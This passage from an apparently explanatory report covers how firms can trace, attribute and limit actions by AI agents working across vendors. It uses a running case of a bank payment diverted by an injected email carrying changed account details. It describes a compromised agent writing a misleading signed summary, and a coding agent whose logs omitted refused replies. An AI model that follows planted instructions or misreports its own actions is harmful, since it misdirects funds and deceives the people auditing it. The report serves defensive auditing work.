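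Software that analyses the log afterwards has a similar limit. According to *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), tracing an action back to earlier messages describes the evidence in the visible history but does not establish what caused the action inside the model. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing which agents acted under which delegation. An injected call appears under the clerk's delegation like any other, and the method does not determine whether planted text prompted it.

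Readers tend to give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to investigate runs and identify which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own account. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

An experiment is better evidence of cause. The bank could restore everything the agent had read before the payment, disconnect the payment tool, and rerun the payment step 50 times with the original email and 50 times with the changed bank details removed from it. If the model chose the account ending 4471 in nearly every run with the details and in none without them, the email very probably caused the error. The bank would need the stored content and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Surapani and colleagues describe a research system that records what each step depended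 on and can rerun selected steps.

Signatures leave a similar gap for people. Cryptography can prove that someone holding a particular key signed a request, but not that the person understood and intended what followed, a distinction that Surapani and colleagues draw.

### Delegation records that travel with the task

Combining logs after a dispute requires every vendor to cooperate. Several proposals would instead attach a signed record to the task, so that each company has the history when it acts. Sweeney notes that no standard yet defines a portable, unalterable record of which agent used whose credential, for what purpose, and through which chain of delegation.

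*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes one of the more complete designs, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. The bank would issue a signed record with the clerk's identifier, her instruction in plain words, the permitted tools, the class of data and an expiry time. Each hand-over adds an entry with the agent, the time and a short summary of the agent's action. Each entry's signature covers everything before it, so nobody can remove or alter an earlier entry unnoticed. Vendor C could check the whole record offline with the bank's public key and the session identifier.

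Anyone who checks an HDP record must reject it if it has expired or exceeds its limit on the number of hand-overs. Other software must check whether an action fits the clerk's instruction and the permitted tools. HDP also cannot detect a misleading summary in a genuine entry, so a payments agent compromised by prompt injection could add "verified supplier's new account" with a valid signature. In the current version, every signature uses the issuer's key, so an entry for vendor C would prove that the bank vouched for the hand-over, but not that vendor C took part. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

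Other drafts cover narrower parts of the problem. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record of the exact request the bank authorised, paired with a record of the request the system sent. If the account number changed in between, the two records would differ. Sweeney describes a proposal in which the user signs a receipt and stores it in an append-only log before the agent starts. That would suit a bank's customer better than its clerk, because the customer may not want to rely on the company running her agent.

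### How often firms can trace an action

The best-known figure comes from a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata. Surapani and colleagues report that only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment. The figure is a rough guide because organisations rated themselves and Strata sells software for the problem. Some organisations may have overestimated their ability, since a firm may not discover gaps in its logs until it has to trace an action.

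Studies suggest that agent software is part of the difficulty. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. They also compared 365 unaltered logs with the independent record and judged that 33, or 9%, would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from the coding agent that dropped refused replies. Dalugoda cites an index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

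These studies measure whether the evidence exists. A bank could test whether staff can use it by picking 50 past payments at random each quarter and asking them to trace each one back to a person, a rule and the documents behind it. An examiner would learn more from the share they complete and the time they take than from a description of the logging system.

### Retention against privacy

Securities and health regulators already require records, though they wrote their rules for people and conventional software. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep core records such as ledgers for six years and business communications for three. Their electronic storage must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original. A hash-linked log helps with the audit trail, but it only reveals that an entry has changed, so the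 firm also needs a copy of the original entry.

The rule does not mention prompts, so a broker has to decide which of an agent's inputs and outputs fall into the rule's categories. FINRA's suggestions are more direct and, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), include prompt and output logs and a record of which model version the firm used and when.

HIPAA requires hospitals and their vendors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, but it doesn't specify which fields to log. It also requires them to keep certain compliance documents for six years, though it's unclear whether this covers every log entry. Surapani and colleagues observe that the audit requirements in HIPAA and in the payment card industry's standard assume a single application. A hospital whose appointments agent works through three vendors could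 have an adequate log at each vendor and still be unable to trace one patient's record across all three.

Detailed logs can conflict with EU data protection law, which bars firms from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A log with the full text of every email, contract and patient message is also a second copy of the firm's most sensitive files and an attractive target for attackers. Fingerprints and references take less space and reveal less, but if vendor A deletes email 88213, no one can tell from a fingerprint alone what the agent read.

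aiAuthZ offers a partial way out. It encrypts the content and computes the chain from fingerprints of it. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, and the chain still verifies. The bank could then prove that a decision took place and what its outcome was, though it could no longer read the email or repeat the experiment. Fingerprints of short values need extra care, because a computer can try all 100 million eight-digit account numbers within minutes. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint, and later destroying that value, prevents this.

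The bank might therefore keep the decision records for six years and the content for one year, since most suppliers would have complained about a missing payment by then. It would need to suspend erasure for any payment in dispute. A hospital might keep content for a shorter period, because each stored message adds to the harm of a breach.

### Logs against a fast agent

Even a perfect log does not stop a payment. An injected agent could reach the bank's daily limit in under a minute, and the warning from Manus came only after the hostile code had run. The sooner someone compares a log with another record, the more money it can save. If the bank reconciles its logs each night, it may lose $500,000 first. If it reconciles them after every session, before starting the next, a session budget of $50,000 caps the loss before the check.

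A log can also prevent unrecorded payments through a payment system if that system refuses any request without a matching entry, although the entry could still be false. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and writing a tamper-evident record before the action ran. At 800 tool calls a day, that adds up to less than seven seconds.

Once the bank detects a problem, it can use the log to find which tokens to revoke and which vendors hold them. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a service that receives a revocation warning to stop using the affected tokens and cached decisions without undue delay. Subscribing to these warnings is optional, so the bank needs its vendors to agree beforehand to subscribe.

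The log also determines how precisely the bank can warn others. Klue's first alert did not tell customers which of them were affected. If the bank can list every supplier record that the compromised agent read and every request it sent, it can notify only those suppliers. The same evidence supports a claim against vendor C, which may deny that its agent confirmed the account ending 4471. The bank can settle that point in advance by requiring vendor C to sign each verification report and keeping the signed copy.
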